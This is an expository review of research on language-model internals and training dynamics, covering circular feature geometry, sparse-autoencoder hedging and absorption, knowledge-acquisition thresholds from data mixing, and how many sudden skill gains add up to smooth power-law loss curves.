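A language model could represent months in a circle because their names are correlated in text, or because questions such as "What is five months after November?" require modular addition. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Engels and colleagues, who found circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and the larger Mistral 7B. Despite its clean circles, GPT-2 small correctly answered only 8 of 49 such questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. This suggests that its circles come from co-occurrence rather than arithmetic.

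In Mistral 7B, transferring only the circular part of a layer's activity from one question to another changed the answer almost as much as transferring all of it. The circle therefore contains information that affects the answer, but this doesn't show that the model uses the circle to do the addition. A circle that forms through co-occurrence could later become useful for arithmetic.

### Similar geometry across training runs

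When features are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and chance determines which one a network learns. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlations between features narrow this range of arrangements. Their networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it into fewer dimensions than there were classes, and had to output the class with the most evidence.

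There were three versions of the data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner, and their inputs were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring and neighbours were often active together, much like the months. For each version, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and measured the angles between class directions in every network. The table shows the average correlation of these angles between two networks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement:

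| Correlation in the data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Pairing has less effect in larger networks, probably because it directly constrains only the angles between paired classes. With six classes, that is 3 of 15 angles, but with 90 classes it is 45 of 4,005. The ring, by contrast, relates every class to every other.

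Because of the shared geometry, small input changes that caused one network to give a wrong answer could do the same to another. When the researchers tested this, the changes worked on the second network 5% of the time with independent data, 33% with pairs and 98% with the ring.

Paired classes ended up at right angles, as in the roomier networks of Elhage and colleagues, rather than close together like words in a cluster. The tasks probably explain this difference, because correlation limits the possible arrangements but the loss function determines which is best. A model that has to restore a list of words does better if "December" raises the readout for "Christmas", but one that has to name the class with the most evidence does worse if one class raises the score of another.

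Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also agreed closely across runs, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the width of the compressed layer. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions. The agreement disappeared when the researchers started from a model pretrained on about 14 million varied images. The ten classes were then almost evenly spaced, in a different order each time. The researchers think this happened because the pretrained model hardly ever confused the classes, so there was no pattern of confusion to shape the geometry. This was a single test on ten output directions, and it doesn't show what diverse pretraining does to features in earlier layers.

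### How correlation misleads sparse autoencoders

Correlation also affects sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding features in language models. Each direction in an autoencoder's list is called a latent, and ideally it corresponds to one feature of the model.

If the list of latents is too short, one latent may combine several correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. One of their examples has two features at right angles and a single latent. The first feature, say "mentions an American city", is active alone 30% of the time. The second, "mentions New York", is active 10% of the time, always together with the first.

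A latent that points exactly along the first feature does not capture the second when it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. The best direction mixes in about 0.3 units of the second feature for each unit of the first and lowers the error to 0.07. Minimising reconstruction error therefore produces a latent that combines "American city" with a little of "New York", although the model represents the two features separately.

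With anticorrelated features, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. When features were correlated but could also occur separately, either a strong enough penalty on activity or a second latent prevented the mixing.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked whether the old latents shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. In autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2b, hedging fell steeply as the number of latents rose from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero.

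A longer list causes a different error, absorption. Suppose the autoencoder has a latent for each of the two city features. Both should be active on a passage about New York. But if the New York latent also includes the "American city" direction, the autoencoder can get the same reconstruction with the general latent off. With the frequencies above, this lowers the average number of active latents from 0.5 to 0.4, so a penalty on activity favours it. The general latent then appears to mean "American city" but is inactive for New York. Shi and colleagues describe such a case in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short".

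Long lists can also split one feature into many latents, even when features are uncorrelated. The same survey describes an artificial dataset with only two underlying features, where a list of 1,000 random latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity combined than the best list of two. Finding several specialised latents therefore doesn't establish that the model has several specialised features.

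The number of latents an autoencoder may activate at once also affects how well it recovers individual features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports tests on artificial data with correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered the true features. Every latent was a mixture of features when only 5 could be active, while many were still correct when 18 could be.

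A latent that merges two features may not be a mistake, because the language model may have already merged them, as Shi and colleagues point out. In the bag-of-words network, the directions for "Christmas" and "December" overlap because the network uses that overlap. An autoencoder that separated them completely would match the list of words better but describe the network less accurately. Prieto and colleagues suggest testing sparse autoencoders on their networks, since both the words and their directions are known.

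### What the bag-of-words model leaves out

A bag of words discards word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input. It also treats "may" as one feature whether the word is a verb or a month. A language model can use context to separate such meanings, and it builds many features that don't correspond to any single word.

The bag-of-words network only has to reconstruct its input, and its loss weights every word's error equally. A language model has to predict the next token, so it can discard information that doesn't help and represent a feature in whatever form later layers use. In modular addition, for example, the computation in later layers can produce a geometry that correlations in the data don't explain.

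The network also uses the same vectors to store words and to read them back. The argument about weight norms relies on this, and Prieto and colleagues leave networks that use separate vectors to future work. They also don't have a complete theory of when constructive interference outweighs filtering.

The strength of the correlations depends partly on passage length, which the researchers chose. Longer passages contain more words. But fewer principal components account for 95% of the variation, and a linear readout can reproduce more of the network's output. A language model has no fixed passage length. Some of its features depend on the last few words and others on the whole document, so the 522 and 4,073 words in the experiment don't indicate what share of a language model's features benefit from interference.

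## When mixing datasets creates a sharp threshold

A language model trained only on short biographies stores more facts as its size increases, without sudden jumps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this using invented people with attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. With enough training, models of many sizes reached the 2 bits per parameter mentioned earlier, so doubling the parameters doubled the number of facts. Adding web text to the training data can create a size threshold, below which the model learns almost none of the biographies.

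### Biographies mixed with web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed similar biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the mixing ratio $r$, here the share of training tokens from biographies. The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

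These results are averaged over three training runs of a 70-million-parameter model, each on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 invented people. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy on biographies |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The change was sharper in a model with 410 million parameters trained on biographies of 1.28 million people. Accuracy was at chance up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. At a fixed ratio, accuracy also stayed near zero until the models passed a critical size, then rose above 60%. The critical size was smaller for higher ratios. The loss on biographies showed the same transitions, so the strict scoring didn't cause them.

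The smaller number of exposures to each person at low ratios doesn't explain the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the 70M model's training at a ratio of 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, and accuracy was still near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The model trained at a ratio of 0.45 scored 58% after only about 450 exposures. A 410M model's accuracy at a ratio of 0.2 also stayed near zero after about 200 exposures.

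The model is also large enough to store the biographies. Each person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 people require about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70M model could store 140 million bits.

As the mixing ratio fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew much faster than the drop in exposures alone would explain. Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the results at ratios of 0.3 and above. On that curve, reaching 40% accuracy takes 3.5 times as many steps at a ratio of 0.3 as at 0.4. It would take 1.33 times as many if only the number of exposures mattered. At a ratio of 0.25, training took more than twice as long as the curve predicts.

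The threshold also appears when models learn procedures rather than memorise facts. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. They mixed the modified collection with FineWeb-Edu and again found thresholds in both model size and mixing ratio. At a ratio of 0.4, a model solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 5% of all possible problems, so it had learned a procedure. They found similar results with the task of finding the largest of 30 numbers.

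### When biographies are worth storing

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds through capacity, which here means stored information in bits rather than dimensions. They treat a fully trained model as the best possible learner, one that reaches the lowest average loss that its capacity of $M$ bits allows. If it uses $m$ bits for biographies and the rest for web text, its loss is

$$L = r\,L_{\text{bio}}(m) + (1-r)\,L_{\text{web}}(M-m).$$

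Let $s_{\text{bio}}$ and $s_{\text{web}}$ be the amounts by which one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on each dataset. Moving a unit from web text to biographies lowers the total loss only if $r\,s_{\text{bio}} > (1-r)\,s_{\text{web}}$, so biographies are worth storing above a critical ratio of

$$r^{*} = \frac{s_{\text{web}}}{s_{\text{bio}} + s_{\text{web}}}.$$

For example, suppose a unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 1 and the loss on web text by 0.25. The critical ratio is then $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. At a ratio of 0.19, the model does better if it uses all its capacity for web text, however often training repeats the biographies. A larger model has already learned more of the web's common patterns, so its next unit might lower the web loss by only 0.11. Its critical ratio would then be $0.11/1.11$, or about 0.1.

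The critical ratio follows a power law if the web loss does. With $L_{\text{web}}(M) = C + AM^{-\alpha}$, the value of the next unit is the slope of this curve, $s_{\text{web}} = \alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The value of a bit spent on biographies is the frequency $p$ with which each fact appears within the biographies. When the critical ratio is small, this gives

$$r^{*} \approx \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

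Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha \approx 0.283$ from the loss on FineWeb-Edu. Doubling a model's capacity should therefore reduce the critical ratio to about 41% of its previous value, and increasing capacity tenfold should reduce it to about 5%. So a small model may learn nothing from a dataset that is very useful to a large one, which is a problem for developers who use small models to choose data for large ones.

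### Why the change is abrupt

A model learns the most useful patterns in web text first, so each further unit of capacity used for web text helps gradually less. In the biographies, each invented person appears equally often, so every bit of biography lowers the loss by the same amount, and all the facts become worth storing at the same mixing ratio.

If the facts differed in value, the change would be more gradual. Suppose a unit of capacity still lowers the web loss by 0.25, but the biographies fall into four equal groups, with values of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 per unit. These groups become worth storing at ratios of about 0.11, 0.2, 0.33 and 0.5, so accuracy rises in four steps. With thousands of different values, it would rise smoothly, although each fact would still have its own threshold. Gu and colleagues expect this for real collections such as Wikipedia, which mix simple facts with complex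 explanations.

Even with equal facts, the formula doesn't predict an instant jump. As biographies take up capacity, less remains for web text, and the next unit of web text becomes more valuable. If the 70M model can store 140 million bits and its threshold is at a ratio of 0.25, it should store all the biographies by a ratio of about 0.28, but it scored only 58% at 0.45. However, most of this model's parameters are in its token tables. Counting only the other 19 million or so would move the predicted end of the transition to 0.38, so the predicted width depends heavily on how one counts capacity.

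### Testing the power law

To test the relation between frequency and model size, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups with unequal frequencies. Their biographies made up 1% of training tokens. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold frequency decreased with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 the theory predicts.

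They also tested models trained by other developers, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about Wikidata facts. Nobody knows exactly how often each fact appeared in those models' training data, so they used monthly page views of the matching Wikipedia articles instead. For each model, they estimated the popularity threshold above which it correctly answered at least 60% of the questions. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, though the exponent differed between families.

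The PopQA result is weaker evidence for the theory, because any account in which larger models learn rarer facts predicts a falling threshold, and page views are only a rough guide to frequency. The relation between the threshold and model size is also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

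### Learning more by showing less

The formula suggests that removing some of the biographies could help the model learn the rest. With fewer people and the same mixing ratio, each remaining person appears more often, so the critical ratio falls. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410M model at a mixing ratio of 0.2. The last column below estimates accuracy on the people who remained in the training data, assuming the model could only guess about the others.

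| Share of 1.28 million people kept | Accuracy over all of them | Approximate accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 74% |
| 25% | 23.5% | 93% |

Keeping slightly more than half the people gave the best total, but keeping a little more than that reduced it to almost nothing. At a ratio of 0.2, the threshold lies between 56.25% and 62.5% of the people. From that range, the formula gives a critical ratio of about 0.3 for the full dataset, which is consistent with the earlier jump from chance at 0.3 to 80% at 0.4.

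The other remedy is to keep every person but state the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues used the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each. They added short entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and kept the total share of biography tokens at 10%. They trained the 410M model further from an existing checkpoint, then tested it on people's birth year and month. When the added entries amounted to 10% of the original biography tokens, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Keeping only half the biographies, without adding short entries, also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

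Such large gains from small changes in frequency are expected near a threshold. But the remedies don't give the model more capacity. Subsampling drops some facts completely, and short entries keep only the details that someone chose to include.

### Does the best possible learner explain training?

The capacity argument describes the best final state, but training may not reach it. The 70M model at a ratio of 0.3 had 7% accuracy after 32 billion tokens and passed 40% only with much longer training. In the theory, the threshold depends only on the data and the model's capacity, but the measured threshold also depends on when training stops.

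The web loss in the subsampling experiment also fits the theory badly. If storing biographies uses capacity that web text needs, the web loss should rise only when the model stores them. The loss was 2.668 with the full dataset at a ratio of 0.2, and between 2.686 and 2.688 in all four subsampled runs, including the one that learned almost no biographies. With the full dataset at a ratio of 0.3, it rose to 2.722 while accuracy on biographies stayed at chance. These models may have learned something about the biographies that exact-match accuracy doesn't measure, but they don't look like ideal learners, which would ignore anything not worth storing.

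An earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that a mixture can slow learning even when the rest of the data contains little worth storing. Only an eighth of the tokens described people the model was supposed to learn about. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model had stored 20 times less about the useful people than a model trained for 100 exposures without the extra data. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored 1.3 times less than the comparison model had after 100. Putting a special token before each useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. The token adds no capacity, so most of the original loss must have come from how training proceeded.

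Longer training helped in that experiment but hardly at all in the 70M model at a ratio of 0.2. One possible reason is that facts about people who rarely reappear can slow learning but take up little of the model's capacity in the long run. Web text has recurring patterns that continue to compete with the biographies for capacity.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes how this competition could work during training. In its mixture of regression tasks, a feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the feature's strength within that task. The best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility, much as the best learner in Gu and colleagues' theory stores the most valuable facts. A small network moves towards a rare feature when examples of it appear, but later updates from common tasks undo the change. A larger network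 has already learned the common tasks well, so their gradients are weak and the network retains the rare feature until more examples of it appear.

To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues added artificial tasks to the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In one comparison, they kept a task's total frequency the same but changed its spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Wide gaps led to a higher loss. This supports their account that models forget a task between exposures, since the best possible learner would do equally well with any spacing.

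*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) likewise argues that capacity allocation can't predict when a model will learn something. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into the ordinary text used to train small Pythia models. The targeted ability formed in all 10 runs above a minimum concentration of these passages and in none of the 12 below it. Models that had trained too long on ordinary text could no longer learn the ability, but resetting the weights that determine which tokens the model attends to made it learnable again in all six cases, without changing the models' size. These are small experiments by one researcher, but they suggest that a threshold can depend on a model's training history.

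A direct test would take a 70M model that has learned the biographies at a ratio of 0.45 and continue training it at 0.2. If storing biographies isn't worthwhile at that ratio, the model should gradually forget them. If it keeps them, the low ratio had only prevented the model from learning biographies it could have retained.

### When variety speeds up learning

Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that the two datasets share no information. This assumption is reasonable for invented biographies and web text, but less so for most real datasets. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that domains such as code, mathematics and English share their most common skills and differ mainly in their rare ones. Mixing tasks that have something in common can help a model learn each one sooner.

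Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found a large effect of this kind. In-context learning is the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. In their linear regression task, every sequence has its own hidden coefficients, and the model must work them out from earlier pairs of inputs and outputs. The loss typically stays flat for thousands of steps, then drops quickly. Kim and colleagues trained transformers on every combination of six such tasks and recorded the average number of steps before this drop:

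| Tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of 2 bits | Parity of 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | More than 1,000,000 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The batch size was the same throughout, so a model learning six tasks was trained on a sixth as many examples of each per step. It therefore began to learn linear regression after about 110 times fewer examples of that task. The transition also became steeper, with the time from the start of the drop to near-complete learning falling from 5,500 steps to 500. For quadratic regression, mixing made the transition start earlier but not steeper, as it still took more than 2,000 steps.

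Kim and colleagues think the plateau is the time a model needs to learn something that all the tasks require, and that training on several tasks together makes this common part easier to find. Their evidence is that a model that had just left the plateau on one task learned another more quickly. They don't know what the common part is, but it must involve more than looking up earlier items in the sequence, because training a model to do that first didn't shorten the plateaus much. Adding Regbench, a task with sequences generated by random automata, shortened the other tasks' plateaus, but adding those tasks didn't shorten the plateau of Regbench.

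Later experiments found similar benefits in other tasks. In *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025), a model trained only on addition got stuck on a plateau, while joint training with maximum and median tasks converged in half the steps. The model's number representations became organised before its accuracy on addition rose, and the benefit depended on whether the tasks were compatible. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes a geographic task that a model failed to learn by itself but learned when trained on a mixture of seven tasks.

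Variety in the facts themselves can have the opposite effect. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies alone. Its accuracy plateaued near zero for a time almost proportional to the number of people described. During this plateau, the model was learning to attend to a person's name when predicting a fact about them. The plateau disappeared when the researchers supplied attention patterns from a model that had already passed it.

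Every biography requires this use of attention, so a model can learn it from a few people who appear often and then apply it to the rest. Zucchet and colleagues found that unequal frequencies shortened the plateau but made the model slower to learn about the rarest people afterwards. Changing the frequencies during training worked better than keeping them fixed, because an uneven distribution helps the model through the plateau and a more even one helps it learn the remaining facts.

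## Why many sudden improvements add up to a smooth loss curve

The threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments was sharp because their facts were equally common. Skills in text differ widely in frequency, so a model might learn each one suddenly but at a different time from the others, and the average loss could still fall smoothly.

Real loss curves aren't smooth everywhere. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that improvement typically slows abruptly at one point early in training. Before and after that point, the curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is how a power law looks.

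### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues turned the argument from averaging into a formula. In their quantization model, knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, and a network has either learned a skill or not. It learns the most frequently used skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the skill of rank $k$ matters for a share

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

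of all examples, where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose each example depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on its examples from $b$ to $a$. Once the network has learned the first $n$ skills, the mean loss is

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The part of the loss above $a$ falls as a power of the number of skills, even though each skill is either fully learned or not learned at all. At $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of skills reduces this part of the loss to 76% of its previous value.

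Predicting the loss also requires assumptions about what the network needs to learn each skill. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size $N$ of the network, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If the network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, a dataset of $D$ examples is large enough for every skill with $Dp_k \ge \tau$. Solving $Dp_n = \tau$ gives $n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The exponent for training time $T$ is the same as for $D$ if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

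*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on this model to derive a joint law for model size and the amount of unique data when training repeats a limited corpus. Repetition doesn't add new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique data there is.

### Five hundred parity tasks

Multitask sparse parity has the structure that the quantization model assumes. Michaud and colleagues used 500 tasks with $\alpha = 0.4$, each the parity of three out of 100 bits. The table shows how the mean loss would change if a network learned the tasks strictly in order and each one instantly:

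| Task | Share of the examples | Loss left after learning it | Drop, relative to the loss just before | Learning time, relative to the first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35% | 65% | 35% | 1 |
| 10th | 1.4% | 26% | 4.9% | 25 |
| 100th | 0.05% | 6.5% | 0.8% | 630 |

The first drop would be obvious in the total, while the hundredth would be hard to see on most plots.

The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the mean loss fell smoothly. When they varied the size of the network or the dataset, each task had a rough minimum size below which the network didn't learn it, and the mean loss again followed a power law.

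In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured how much averaging smooths the loss curve. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of unequal frequency. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop in loss on the median task.

The speed of improvement fits the theory less well. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, learning time grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$, which would make the hundredth task take about 185 times as long as the first instead of 630 times. The mean loss fell as $T^{-0.45}$ rather than the predicted $T^{-0.29}$. Accounting for the faster learning of rare tasks would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Much of the remaining gap may arise because the experiment had 500 tasks, while the theory assumes infinitely many. In the table, the loss falls tenfold between the first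 and the hundredth task, which is faster than $n^{-0.4}$. Including this effect gives an exponent of about 0.44.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues note that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. The domino effect would help explain why, since it shortens the time needed to learn rare skills.

### Why the drops overlap

The quantization model assumes that learning is sudden but doesn't explain why. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a model simple enough to solve on paper. It already contains the answer to every parity task, in the form of a function $g_k$ that equals $+1$ or $-1$ on examples of task $k$ and zero on all others. Training only has to set the strength of each function, which is the product of two parameters:

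$$f = \sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k, \qquad R_k = a_kb_k.$$

The gradient for $a_k$ is proportional to $b_k$, and the other way round. If both start near zero, the skill improves very slowly at first, then faster as the two parameters grow. With a target strength of 1 and a learning rate $\eta$, the result is an S-shaped curve:

$$R_k(T) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{R_k(0)}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_kT}}.$$

Suppose every skill starts at a millionth of its target strength. Skill $k$ then takes 10.9 units of time to reach 5% of its target and another 5.9 to reach 95%, where one unit is $1/(2\eta p_k)$. The unit is longer for a rarer skill, so both the wait and the rise take longer, and the rise is sudden only relative to the wait. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the tenth skill's rise lasts 25 times as many steps as the first one's.

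The learning of rarer skills also overlaps more. The second skill starts to rise only after the first has finished, but when the hundredth reaches 5%, 26 of the more common skills are still between 5% and 95%. The later part of the total loss curve is smooth because each drop is small and many happen at once.

Nam and colleagues tested the formula on a real two-layer network by fitting one constant to a network trained on a single task, then using it to predict when a network would learn each of five tasks. The predicted starting times were close, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one. Computing one parity takes several hidden neurons, and each neuron follows an S-shaped curve at its own speed. In a real network, the improvement on even a three-bit parity is therefore a sum of smaller improvements.

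Their derivation of the exponent for training time also shows how little the total reveals. In the formula, the remaining loss on a skill depends on time only through the product $p_kT$. For any learning curve $F$ with this property that falls to zero quickly enough, and for a very large number of skills,

$$L(T) = \sum_k p_k\,F(p_kT) \propto T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The power-law exponent is the same whether $F$ is a sudden drop or a gradual decline such as $F(u) = e^{-u}$. A power law in the mean loss is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything suddenly. That evidence has to come from the individual losses that make up the mean.

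### Tokens that depend on several skills

Each example in multitask sparse parity depends on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, by analogy with traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. A polygenic example depends on several skills, so its loss can fall in several steps.

Minniti and colleagues built a simple polygenic case in which each answer depends on two parities, one specific to a single task and the other shared by many tasks. The answer is 0 if both parities are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither parity can't get its loss below 0.81 bits. A network that can compute only the task's own parity answers correctly when that parity is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss is 0.5 bits. In the experiment, the loss on one of these tasks paused near 0.5 bits and fell again when the network learned the shared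 parity.

To find out which kind is typical of text, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. For the six smaller models, the mean loss fell as $N^{-0.083}$, so doubling the size lowered it by about 6%. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. More typically, it dropped at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

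The Pythia models' losses on individual tokens also didn't form two separate groups, unlike losses on the parity tasks, where a network has either solved an example or is guessing. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits contributed most of the mean.

If most tokens are polygenic, splitting the loss by token isn't enough to find individual skills. Suppose a token depends on 20 skills, each of which lowers its loss by 0.1 bits at a different time. Its loss falls from 2 bits to zero in steps that are hard to distinguish from the noise between checkpoints. Two unrelated skills also look like a single skill if the model happens to learn them at the same time, because the tokens that depend on them have similar loss curves.

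In their study of stepwise token learning, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and code, and tracked its loss on individual tokens. These curves looked simpler. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell within a limited period and then levelled off. The researchers fitted each token's loss with a single S-shaped curve and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. The distribution of learning times, combined with one average shape for the drop, closely reproduced the slope of the mean loss.

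However, fitting one S-shaped curve to a token's loss can't show how many skills the token depends on. If the loss fell in five small steps, the fit would return one broad step. Wang and colleagues present the fit as a way to find a token's main drop, and don't claim that learning follows this exact formula. Their result is therefore compatible with most tokens being polygenic.

### Splitting the loss by direction

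Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra developed a method for polygenic tokens in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They call it POLCA, short for projection-oriented loss change allocation. It divides the change in each token's loss among different directions in parameter space, on the assumption that a model learns different skills by moving in different directions. It works as follows:

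1. Choose the directions. At regular points in training, the method finds the direction along which the average loss has the strongest curvature, at right angles to all the directions it has already chosen. It later discards directions along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since these mostly reflect parameters bouncing back and forth.
2. Split the loss. For a direction $b$ and an example $x$, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately
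$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$
which is the slope of the example's loss along $b$ times the distance the parameters moved along $b$. The method adds a correction for curvature. The running total of these changes is the example's loss curve for that direction.
3. Group the curves. For each direction separately, a clustering algorithm puts examples with similar curves together and leaves out those that fit no group.

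For example, suppose the slopes of a token's loss along two directions are $-2$ and $+1$, and the parameters move by 0.1 along each. The first direction contributes $-0.2$ and the second $+0.1$, so the loss falls by 0.1. Tokens are grouped separately for each direction, so the same token can belong to different groups for the two directions.

The researchers first tried POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. The model must compute a digit for each position in the answer, and some digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. In $345 + 172$, the hundreds digit requires a carry because $4 + 7 = 11$. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the positions but not the carries. With POLCA, one direction separated out a digit position and another separated out the carries.

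They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after the first step, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another of appositives, such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital, grew quickly". Along the same direction, the loss on phrases that only looked like appositives, such as items in a list, tended to move the opposite way. For some groups, the loss changed suddenly along their direction while the ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. When the researchers grouped the ordinary loss curves instead, they found sudden changes only very early in training.

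### How to tell whether the steps are real

Any smooth curve can be split into sudden parts. For example, a loss that falls steadily from 4 bits to 2 bits can be written as the sum of 1,000 sudden drops of 0.002 bits each, spread evenly over training. POLCA allows even more ways to split the curve, because a sudden drop along one direction can cancel a sudden rise along another and leave the total flat. The parts are therefore evidence of sudden improvements only if they match something that exists independently of the split.

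The carries in the addition task pass this test. Whether a digit requires a carry follows from the arithmetic, and POLCA doesn't use that information. The researchers also repeated the analysis with random directions. In the last column below, a "late change" means that a group's curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the mean loss had already levelled off:

| Curves used to group the tokens | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late change |
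|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with the chosen directions | 97% | 36% |

Random directions separated the carries almost as well as the chosen ones, although their best group contained a smaller share of all the carries. The carry group therefore doesn't depend on one particular way of splitting the loss, but the late changes do. The measure also records only when a curve bends most sharply, and even a gradual curve has such a point. The 36% is therefore evidence that some learning continued after the mean loss levelled off, but not that it was sudden.

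The English groups are harder to judge. The researchers gave a group a simple description if one or two parts of speech accounted for at least 70% of its tokens, or at least 70% of the words at a given position before those tokens. Some groups could meet this condition by chance, since nouns and punctuation are common. Random groups of the same size would show how often that happens. The researchers also refined the descriptions by hand after reading examples. They tested only small models, and the method needs frequent checkpoints, which take a lot of storage and compute to save and analyse for large models.

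Defining a skill in advance avoids having to interpret groups afterwards. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks how well Pythia-160M chooses between two names to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80. The average loss can thus hide a temporary decline in a skill as well as an improvement.

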